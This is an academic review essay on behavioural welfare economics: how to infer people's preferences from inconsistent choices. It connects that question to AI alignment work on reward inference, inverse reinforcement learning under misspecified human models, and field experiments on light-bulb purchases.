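Kőszegi and Rabin describe the main difficulty with their own approach. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose that now if she could. When labour comes, she asks for one. Her later choice should be respected if she had failed to imagine the pain, a mistake called projection bias, but her earlier choice should be respected if she had a settled wish that gave way under immediate pain. Her prediction was wrong under both explanations, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether she should have the anaesthetic.

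They reply that economists can use other behaviour to tell the theories apart, as they do elsewhere. Projection bias implies that a person's forecasts depend on the state she is in when she makes them. If the woman's prediction changed when she was already in pain from something else, a lack of willpower wouldn't easily explain the change.

This reply works only if the theories predict different behaviour somewhere. In a 2016 essay, Bernheim gives a case in which they don't. Suppose people consider only options that score above a threshold on some measure $u$, and from those take the one with the highest score on another measure $s$. Take two phones, with a threshold of 4:

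| | Score on $u$ | Score on $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Phone P | 8 | 3 |
| Phone Q | 5 | 9 |

Both phones meet the threshold, and the shopper buys Q. One economist says that $u$ measures how good a phone is and $s$ how noticeable it is, so the shopper has bought the worse phone. A second reverses the two meanings and concludes that the shopper has bought the better one. A third says that the shopper cares about both measures and struggles to reconcile them. All three accounts predict the same purchases in every case. Asking shoppers how satisfied they are might help decide between them, but Bernheim expects reported satisfaction to rise with both measures, because attractive things tend to be noticeable.

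### Specifying how people choose

The economists Salant and Rubinstein also start from a model of the chooser. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), their model assumes that a person has underlying preferences that don't depend on the frame. The frame triggers rules of thumb that turn those preferences into choices, and a planner then picks the frame that leads people to what they prefer.

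Suppose a shopper looks only at the first two phones on a web page and buys the one they prefer. When the page lists A, B, C, the shopper buys B. When it lists B, C, A, the shopper buys C. These purchases conflict if each is taken to show which of the three phones the shopper likes best. But an economist who knows that the shopper compares only the first two can infer from the first purchase that the shopper prefers B to A, and from the second that they prefer C to B. The shopper therefore likes C best, and listing it in one of the first two places would help them.

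Manzini and Mariotti, whose model of elimination described the dieter, defend this general approach, which they call model-based welfare economics. A model can settle conflicts that would otherwise stay open, and data can refute it. But an economist with the wrong model can be confidently wrong about what people want. If the shopper had read the whole page and liked whatever was in the middle, the economist could learn nothing from the same two purchases about which phone is best.

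### Ranking options by choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose a welfare criterion that doesn't require a model of the chooser. They set aside what people really want and argue that choices can guide policy simply because they are the person's choices. Under their "unambiguous choice relation", option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and however the choice is framed.

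A hypothetical cafeteria sells fruit, cake and crisps. Joe, a customer, tends to take either the fruit or the cake, whichever is at the front of the counter.

| What is available | Joe's choice with fruit at the front | Joe's choice with cake at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit and cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit and crisps | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake and crisps | Cake | Cake |
| All three | Fruit | Cake |

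Joe never takes crisps when fruit or cake is available, so fruit and cake both rank above crisps. The relation doesn't rank fruit against cake, because he chooses each over the other in one of the frames. This is different from a tie, because if Joe were indifferent, a tiny improvement in the fruit would make it better than the cake. Here he might still take the cake whenever it was at the front.

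The relation cannot contain a cycle. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three could choose none of them, because each would have another ranked above it. But people do choose something. The proof requires the economist to know what the person would choose from all three options, and not only from pairs.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion gives more guidance without overruling some choice. If a rival criterion ranked x above y where theirs doesn't, it would overrule a choice the person made in some situation, when they chose y although x was available.

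The relation often gives a range where standard welfare economics gives a single number. In Bernheim's example, someone would accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame, so owning it benefits that person by at least $3 and at most $5. If framing effects are small, the range is narrow, and Bernheim and Rangel show that it shrinks to the standard answer as those effects disappear. For Ariely and colleagues' anchored prices, the width of the range depends on how much of their original result replicates.

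An obvious complaint is that the relation doesn't rank the options in the cases where policymakers need a ranking. Infante and colleagues call it "rather unhelpful" in its basic form. The cafeteria's director already knew that Joe doesn't care for crisps and wants to know whether to put the fruit or the cake at the front. Bernheim and Rangel would answer that it is better to admit an ambiguity than to hide it in an assumption.

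A more serious objection is that the relation can rank two options in the wrong order. The traveller in the earlier example likes hotel C best, then A, then B, but rules out C whenever B is available because B has more stars and a lower price. Since the traveller never chooses C when B is available, the relation ranks B above C. A planner who followed it would move the traveller from the best-liked hotel to the least-liked one and count this as an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the claim about what the traveller likes comes from a model, and that under another model the traveller cares about stars and price. That reply will not satisfy an economist who has good evidence for the first model.

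### Who decides which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices that people made under a misunderstanding. Discarding a choice can make the ranking more complete, but never less. If Joe takes the cake only because he can't see the fruit behind it, the economist ignores the right-hand column of the table, and fruit ranks above cake. In the unlikely case that the fruit is hidden only on the days when Joe takes it, the economist ignores the left-hand column, and cake ranks above fruit. The decision about which choices to discard can therefore determine which option ranks higher.

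Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood what was on offer and chooses differently when better informed. American visitors to London make this kind of mistake when they look left for traffic that comes from the right and step in front of a car. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, and we can learn what they want by watching them cross when they have noticed the traffic. Evidence of misunderstanding can come from a quiz, from the person's own account, or from brain research. Bernheim and Rangel argue, for example, that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so choices made in the presence of drug cues deserve less weight.

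Economists decide which choices to exclude from a welfare analysis, but they have to defend the decision with evidence. Where evidence is thin but most people would agree that a situation is confusing, Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally excluding the choices people make in it. Anyone who disagrees can put those choices back and see whether the conclusion changes.

Asking people which of their own choices to respect doesn't resolve the conflict between them, because the answer is another choice made in its own frame. Suppose a woman picks the smaller reward when it is immediate but the larger one when choosing a day ahead. If she decides in advance which choice to respect, she is again choosing at a distance, and whether choices made at a distance are better is the point in dispute. Asking her to choose between that choice and the others raises the same problem, and so on without end.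 Following the choice she makes in the most frames doesn't help either, because an economist could create any number of slightly different frames, and a rare frame may be the one in which people understand their options best.

In his 2016 essay, Bernheim narrows the grounds for discarding a choice. He describes a woman who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and who must pick either a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas. Her judgement about fruit is sound even though she is wrong about the box. Bernheim argues that behavioural economists have shown many errors in people's understanding of what their options will give them, but none in their judgement of the outcomes themselves. When an economist thinks that people who know exactly what they are getting still want the wrong things, Bernheim sees a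 disagreement about how to live, in which the economist has no objective basis for overruling them.

On this view, economists need evidence that impatient people misunderstand something before they call impatience a mistake. Bernheim observes that people on their deathbeds rarely wish they had worked more, and he wonders whether the economists who recommend patience for everyone are successful workaholics.

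### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists go further than discarding uninformed choices. They try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly, and judge policies by that. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The best-known work they criticise is by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend nudges, changes in presentation that steer people without removing options. Sunstein and Thaler say that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement, and they consider a decision bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

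Some versions of purification are mathematical. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict with expected utility theory. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and how much more losses weigh than gains. The doctor then removes both effects from the model and chooses the treatment it ranks highest. This assumes that both effects are mistakes and that the patient's real preferences obey expected utility. Some of the people who kept their Allais choices after hearing the case against those choices would dispute that.

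Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They return to the cafeteria and imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he knows everything, never miscalculates and has perfect self-control. By Sunstein and Thaler's standard, SuperReasoner's choice shows what Joe really prefers, so it matters whether he would still take the cake when it is at the front.

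He knows how cake affects his health, how much he would enjoy it, and that its position on the counter is no reason to value it more. But health and enjoyment are different goods, and he may know all the facts about both and still not know how to trade one against the other. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he still feels the same slight pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front. He can follow that pull without making any error of logic or fact. His choices may therefore vary with the display, as Joe's do, and if so, there is no purified preference for the director to satisfy.

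Infante and colleagues point out that a preference made up by an imaginary being is hardly one that Joe already has. SuperReasoner would have to make up such a preference between cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary, if a rational agent had to rank every pair of options.

Economists accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff makes a mistake, because paying less for the same thing is better by any standard. In other cases, people's valuations look irrational, but no rule of reasoning determines which one is right. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, for example, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12.

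### Hausman's answer and Bernheim's

Hausman's position is more cautious than Sunstein and Thaler's. He defines a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what makes a life go well, although satisfying them isn't what makes it go well. When overconfidence, inattention or addiction distorts preferences, he thinks economists should try to remove the distortion before relying on them.

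In his reply to critics, *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) distinguishes three complaints: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose rather than satisfy preferences they haven't expressed. He questions all three. By his critics' account, he thinks we can often tell what matters to someone without assuming an inner agent. For example, if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is good evidence that he would rather have the fruit.

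In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he got to the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he would regret that instead. If someone asked him which setting brings out his true self, his answer might depend on which one he was in.

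Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that in preference reversals, where people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

The critics have shown that an economist can't assume a purified preference exists for every pair of options, but not that such preferences never exist. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed most of their intransitive choices once they saw the conflict, which suggests that some inconsistencies are slips that people want to correct. Joe's regret may also be evidence of such a slip, particularly if he regrets the cake on most days and almost never regrets the fruit. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), economists share the notion of a corrected version of people's actual preferences but have no explicit consensus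 on what that version is.

Infante and colleagues consider Bernheim and Rangel's method similar to purification, because it too removes choices that people made with impaired reasoning. But by 2016 Bernheim had given up the idea of "true preferences". He thinks people weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with the setting. He asks only that economists defer to informed choices, which may conflict with one another. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) defends the field against Sugden and argues that Sugden's alternative has limitations. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden stands by the charge that most behavioural economists who make policy recommendations rely on the idea of an inner rational agent.

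The charge is fair against anyone who claims to know Joe's real preference between fruit and cake, but it is weaker against Bernheim's method. Joe understands both options, so an economist using that method discards neither choice and ranks neither item above the other, which is also the lesson of the SuperReasoner story. Bernheim would then give the director a partial ranking, while Sugden would stop advising planners about welfare and ask which rules give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, including wants that change with the display. Temptation is a difficulty for Sugden's approach, because someone tempted by an option may be happier without it.

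### Leaving well-being out of economics

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the whole project in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that in standard economics "welfare" is only a name for what people choose, so saying that a policy raises someone's welfare means that the person would choose it. Economists use the notion to explain institutions, since an arrangement probably won't last if everyone affected would vote to replace it. In their view, an economist who tells people they would be happier if they chose differently is doing the work of a therapist.

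Defining welfare as choice removes the identification problem, because it leaves no hidden quantity to identify. Kőszegi and Rabin reject a view of this kind as extreme, replying that some planners want to design institutions around what people value, even where people don't choose accordingly, and that economists can help them. Gul and Pesendorfer could agree that such planners exist and still say that advising them isn't economics. But the problem would remain outside economics. The smoker's friend still needs to know whether to hide the cigarettes, and defining welfare as choice gives two answers, one for when the smoker is calm and one for when he has a craving.

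### Where alignment researchers stand

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour add assumptions. Armstrong's research agenda does so openly, as does *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which has users supply a normalisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls for a "structural interpretation", which is close to what the model-based economists want.

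Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, the standard reward model for training AI assistants has no way to leave two answers unranked. Suppose raters choose whichever of two answers appears first, and each answer appears first half the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal scores, as though the raters were indifferent. A developer who used the unambiguous choice relation would conclude only that these comparisons don't rank the answers.

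Some alignment researchers also reject the idea that people have a hidden utility function. They advocate shard theory, which describes human values as many separate influences on decisions, activated by different situations. They developed the theory separately from Bernheim's work.

The fullest argument is in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues. They criticise the assumption that aligning an AI system means matching it to somebody's preferences. A preference ordering shows that a person ranks one outcome above another, but not the values behind the ranking, such as kindness or fairness. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale, so a person may have no complete ranking to match. This is close to what Infante and colleagues say about health and cake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that rationality doesn't require people or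 AI systems to maximise expected utility.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align each system with standards suited to its social role. The people affected by the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, a tutoring program could follow agreed standards for good teaching, even if pupils given two responses usually prefer the one that does their homework. Sugden also looks for terms that people with different aims can accept.

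Negotiation also has problems of evidence. The framing of a proposal may affect what people agree to, and somebody has to decide who takes part. But the pupils, parents and teachers can agree on what a tutor should do without first ranking everything they want.

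## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Researchers who infer preferences by adding assumptions to a record of behaviour can't check the result directly, because nobody has an independent record of what people want. In a simulation, they choose a reward function and a bias, program an artificial person to pursue that reward with that bias, and give the resulting behaviour to a learning program. They can then compare the reward the program infers with the one they chose.

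Chan, Critch and Dragan explain in *Human irrationality* why real subjects are a poor substitute for simulated ones. Experimenters can't assign someone a bias, because people already have a mixture of them, including some that psychologists haven't discovered. Experimenters could ask subjects to state their reward functions, but those statements may also be biased, and an experimenter with a wrong theory of those biases would never find out that it was wrong.

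### Lunch and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* shows walks through a small town laid out as a grid, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one walk, Alice takes the shortest path towards the café but goes into a donut shop just before she gets there. A simple preference for either place is hard to square with this walk, because the other donut shop was closer to where she started and she had almost reached the café.

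Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's route. The model multiplies a reward that is $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how steeply she discounts. Suppose $k$ is 1, the donuts are worth 10 and are 4 steps away, and the café is worth 20 and is 2 steps further on. When she sets out, the donuts count for 10/5 = 2 and the café for 20/7, or about 2.9, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count for 10 and the café for 20/3, or about 6.7, so she goes in.

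Alice is "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee this change of mind. Beth has the same preferences but foresees it. Suppose an 8-step route reaches the café without passing the donut shop. The café is then worth 20/9, or about 2.2, to Beth when she sets out. She knows that on the short route she would end up eating donuts and get only 2, so she takes the longer route.

Given the walk, the learning program calculates the probabilities of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error. It attributes Alice's walk either to a lot of random error or to naive discounting by someone who likes the café somewhat better than donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

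Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with people's. In one test, a person ate donuts on two walks and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent judged that the person preferred the café.

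Both figures are close to even, and they measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy. If people consistently misread one another, a program that made the same mistakes would do well on this test. Evans and colleagues call for other standards.

### Learning the bias as well

Shah and colleagues wanted a program to learn the bias from data, whereas Evans and colleagues had told theirs which biases to look for. Their artificial people walked around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that each step would go as intended, and one was underconfident. Six more planned in the same ways but also made random errors.

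The learner was a value iteration network, a neural network with built-in approximate planning steps. It takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the observed ones. To infer unknown rewards, the program then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the policy matches the observed one.

Shah and colleagues built a method on each of their two alternative assumptions, known rewards and near-optimality. The first method was given the rewards on 7,000 grids, which it used to learn how the person plans, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The second was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together.

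The score was the true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table averages the scores over the six artificial people in each group.

| Method | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes random errors only | 75% | 85% |
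| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near optimal and then learns | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias gave the best average score across all twelve simulated people. But the network only approximates planning, which lowers its scores. For people without random errors, the exact planner scored highest even though its model was wrong for most of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their table supports this only for people who don't make random errors. For the person whose only fault was random error, the exact planner scored 9 per cent and both learning methods scored 91 per cent.

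The task is also forgiving because, unlike most decisions in ordinary life, it has a best option. Somebody with a strong bias may still end up on the best square, and a program that identifies that square can collect most of the reward by going there and staying.

When Shah and colleagues ran the second method without its near-optimal start, its score fell to 2.6 per cent, but it became better at predicting actions on new grids with the walls moved. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent with the near-optimal start. A developer who chose between the two versions by testing their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful about the reward.

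### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person is not the easiest to learn from, contrary to what they had expected. They modelled biases by altering parts of the Bellman equation. For example, they replaced the choice of the best action with a softmax, made good outcomes seem more likely than they are, shrank large gains and losses, or ignored everything beyond the next few steps. They could adjust the strength of each bias.

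The first simulations used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learning program was given the person's bias and its exact strength. After observing 30 steps, it inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a rational one, provided the bias had the right strength. This held for every bias except the distortion of gains and losses, and optimism helped most.

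Planning fewer steps ahead can make a simulated driver worse at driving but more revealing about its reward function. In one simulation, the driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake if speed matters a lot.

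Chan and colleagues measured this by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the true reward. With four equally likely rewards, a program that has learned nothing scores log 4, or about 1.39. The program scored 1.38 for the driver who planned seven steps ahead, 0.82 for five steps and 0.69 for three. The last figure is about log 2, the score a program would get if it had narrowed four possibilities down to two.

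They also prove that in some environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while behaviour planned in some irrational way reveals it completely. They suggest asking people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. These gains depend on a precise model of the bias, which the program had only because the researchers supplied it.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Laidlaw and Russell, whose doctor treats patients above some probability of a heart attack, prove how many decisions an observer needs to locate that threshold. If $p$ is the density of cases near the threshold, then

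$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p\,\epsilon}$$

decisions are enough to find it to within $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that $p = 1$, about 370 decisions locate the threshold to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. If the doctor ignores part of the record and the observer doesn't know which part, the number required grows with the square of the precision, so ten times the precision can take a hundred times as many decisions.

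Knowing that the doctor is nearly optimal is not enough to infer the doctor's values. Let $c$ again be the loss from an unnecessary treatment and $1-c$ the loss from a missed heart attack. If risks are evenly spread, a doctor who treats above a probability $t$ loses an average of $(t-c)^2/2$ more per patient than the best rule would. Suppose we know only that this excess is at most 0.005 and that the doctor treats above 10 per cent. Then $c$ could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The doctor might consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, or a thousand times as bad, and watching more decisions wouldn't narrow the range.

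### Learning from people with the wrong model

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans collected ways in which a misspecified model, one that is wrong about how a person chooses, leads to wrong conclusions about that person's preferences. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes he knew the opening hours will infer that he wanted a walk. Similarly, a program that doesn't account for forgetting will infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys doing so.

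Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper. The work lowers her utility by 1 whenever she does it, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A rational person would therefore write the paper on the first day or never, but she writes it on the last day. They fed her choices, one day at a time, into a program that assumed rational planning with some random error. After six days of waiting, the program assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the work. When she finished it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the program now attributed the whole sequence to random error. A second program, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

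Accurate prediction is weak protection against this kind of mistake, especially when plans are long. Suppose someone does a dull task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that infers that the person enjoys dull tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that infers the correct goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may predict fewer days correctly.

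Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person's errors as random could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour. In one of their simulated grids, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. A program that assumes random error infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

Rough models of bias often did much better. A program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually still inferred the reward better than one that assumed random error. For short-sighted people, even the type could be slightly wrong. When the person stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, a program that assumed steep discounting did better than one that assumed random error.

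### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors a model can tolerate. Let $f$ be the rule that the program thinks turns rewards into behaviour, and $g$ the rule that the person really follows. If the person's reward is $R$, the program sees $g(R)$ and returns some reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = g(R)$. The error is harmless if $R'$ always ranks policies in the same order as $R$. They prove that this happens exactly when

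$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every } R,$$

where $t$ is some change to the reward that never affects the ranking of policies. In other words, the person must behave as the assumed rule would for an equivalent reward. (They also require that the assumed rule could have produced the behaviour, and that it would give the right ranking if it were true.)

A wrong guess about a softmax chooser's $\sigma$ passes this test, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

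Small errors of other kinds are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a very wide class of models can't guarantee a good inference if the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount.

Potential shaping can make a small error in the assumed discount factor harmful. Suppose a woman gets a reward of 1 for each year in town A and nothing for a year in town B. Her discount factor is 0.9, and she stays in A. An observer who believes the factor is 0.91 can explain this with the following rewards: 1 for staying in A, 910 for moving to B, −90 for each further year there and −999 for moving back. With a factor of 0.91, the yearly losses in B total 910 when discounted to the time of the move, so they cancel the gain and staying in A is best. With the correct factor of 0.9,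 they total only 810, so a helper who learned these rewards and then planned with that factor would move her to B. With larger numbers, an even smaller error would be just as harmful.

A well-designed program might never choose such extreme rewards, but the theorem concerns what the program can guarantee when nothing rules them out. The example suggests that restricting the possible rewards matters as much as refining the model of the person.

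Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, partly because they assume that the data would identify a single reward if the model were right. But when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can construct, for any set of observations, a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions observed. For example, a driver would have to be unusually likely to turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees, but no more likely than the model predicts to turn it by 12.32.

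People are unlikely to have such biases, so Hong and colleagues add a condition that excludes them. It is called strong log-concavity, and it means roughly that an action which becomes less likely as some reward rises can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Under this condition,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa} \times \text{average error of the model},$$

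where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the condition holds. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's policy, which is zero when the two agree. Halving that error halves the bound, so better models of people bring a guaranteed improvement.

Beth breaks the condition because, as the café gets better, she becomes less likely to take the short route and then more likely. If the café is worth less than 18 to her, she takes the short route and eats donuts. Between 18 and 30, she takes the long route. Above 30, she knows she can walk past the donuts, so she takes the short route again. Hong and colleagues give their own navigation example in which the condition fails, but they report that many natural biases satisfy it. In tests on grids and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. One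 of these tests used a bias they had estimated from real players.

Their bound applies to the reward, not to what a machine later does with it. They point out that some environments would magnify even a small error in the reward, so nobody can bound the damage without knowing where the machine will act.

### Assuming a limit on how badly people do

Rawat and Rust note that econometricians and machine-learning researchers still usually assume that people maximise a reward. The guarantees in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, for example, cover errors in estimating a softmax model but not the possibility that people choose in some other way.

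Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the assumption that people act optimally with a stated limit on how much reward each person loses. Their method keeps every reward function under which each person stays within their limit, and discards the rest. It doesn't need a model of why people fall short of optimal behaviour.

The example of the doctors shows why several imperfect people can be more informative than one. If the doctor who treats at 10 per cent has an excess loss of at most 0.005, $c$ could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Suppose a colleague with the same values and the same limit on excess loss treats at 25 per cent. From the colleague's decisions alone, $c$ must be between 0.15 and 0.35. Both doctors' decisions together narrow the range to between 0.15 and 0.2, even though neither may be following the best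 rule.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining rewards can only shrink as they add people. They also give conditions under which the set converges to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody in the data is close to that policy. They construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error no matter how good the data become. A constant reward always remains in the set, so they need a further rule to choose among the remaining rewards.

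The method depends on correct limits. If $c$ is really 0.05, the colleague who treats at 25 per cent has an excess loss of 0.02, so a limit of 0.005 would exclude the true value. Whoever sets the limit has to know roughly how well each person does by a standard that the program has yet to learn. This is realistic in some settings, such as when a driving instructor can rate pupils without being able to write down what good driving is.

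The method can also include people who discount hyperbolically, but it measures their losses with a constant discount factor. It therefore counts Alice's change of mind at the donut shop as a shortfall. Bernheim asked whether such a change is a mistake, and the choice of a constant discount factor settles that question before the program processes any data.

### Biases from a list

The artificial people in these studies have only the biases that researchers thought of and could program. Chan and colleagues derived theirs from the parts of the Bellman equation, which excludes anchoring on an irrelevant number. Shah and colleagues considered the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come easily to mind, but saw no obvious way to simulate it in a grid world, so they used overconfidence and underconfidence instead. Their learning program was not given the list of biases, but they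 could test it only on artificial people with biases from that list.

Artificial people also have simpler and more consistent biases than real ones. Each has one systematic bias, sometimes with random errors added, and keeps it on every grid. Someone who is impatient about food and overcautious about money would violate Shah and colleagues' assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks.

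Every simulated person has a reward function because a researcher wrote one. A simulation can show that a program would recover a real person's preference between fruit and cake if that person had one and chose in the way the simulation assumes, but not whether the person has such a preference.

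## Field studies that compare choices with informed choices and self-reports

Nobody knows the true reward outside a simulation, so field researchers need a stand-in for it. They use the choices people make when better informed, the limits people set for themselves in advance, or what people say about their wishes or happiness. Each stand-in rests on an assumption about when people are right about their own interests.

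### Light bulbs before and after the facts

In 2010 only 28 per cent of American household sockets that could hold a compact fluorescent bulb had one. A fluorescent bulb costs more than an incandescent, but it lasts much longer and saves about $5 a year, mostly in electricity. Buyers of incandescents may have known this and disliked fluorescent light, or never have thought about the electricity. Several governments banned incandescents, and many supporters of the bans argued that buyers were overlooking the running costs.

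In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) tested that argument online with 1,533 Americans. Most participants first made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents, at different prices. Shops sold either package for about $4. A treatment group then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent, including bulbs and electricity, and answered a quiz question about the difference. A control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then made another 15 choices. Participants had $10 to spend, and the experimenters carried out one of each person's choices at random, so a careless answer could cost money.

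The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30 on average. When the two bulbs cost the same, it raised the share who chose the fluorescent by 12 percentage points, to 77 per cent, while the other 23 per cent still preferred incandescents.

Allcott and Taubinsky can treat the $2.30 as the size of a mistake only by assuming that the information was a "pure nudge", which corrects people's beliefs and draws their attention to energy costs but has no other effect. This makes the informed choice the standard for judging the uninformed one, in line with Bernheim and Rangel's rule for discarding uninformed choices. Under this assumption, a subsidy helps the people it persuades to buy the bulb if their mistake is larger than their dislike of it. The payment itself is neither a net gain nor a net loss, because it only moves money from taxpayers to buyers.

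| Buyers who switch because of | Extra value they put on incandescents | Average mistake | Average gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first dollar of subsidy | $0.50 | $2.11 | $1.61 |
| The second dollar | $1.50 | $2.16 | $0.66 |
| The third dollar | $2.50 | $3.41 | $0.91 |
| The fourth dollar | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$1.73 |
| A ban, having refused at every price | $15 (assumed) | $1.77 | −$13.23 |

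The best subsidy is therefore about $3. A ban makes buyers worse off by an average of 44 cents per package, mainly because of the 4 per cent who refused a free fluorescent bulb when the incandescents cost $10. Nobody knows exactly how much those people would pay to avoid the bulb, but the ban would do more harm than good even if they would pay only $10. These figures leave out pollution.

The conclusion about the ban depends more heavily on the pure-nudge assumption. People may undervalue savings that arrive in many small amounts, and showing them the total may not correct this. In a rough calculation that allows for a large additional bias of this kind, Allcott and Taubinsky find that the ban makes buyers better off by $1.22 per package and that the best subsidy rises to $8. The treatment also didn't leave all buyers fully informed. When a later survey asked about the electricity savings,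 only about 30 per cent of the treatment group gave roughly the figure they had read. Experimenters can also sway people by seeming to want a certain answer. Allcott and Taubinsky checked for this by also telling some participants about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks, such as its mercury and slow warm-up, and found no significant difference.

They then tested the information on real shoppers. In four large home-improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington, research assistants gave 1,087 customers a short survey on a tablet and a discount coupon. Half the customers also saw what each kind of bulb would cost them to run. The information changed the share buying fluorescents by 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An extra 20 per cent off fluorescents raised the share by about 10 points, so shoppers hadn't simply settled on a bulb before they arrived.

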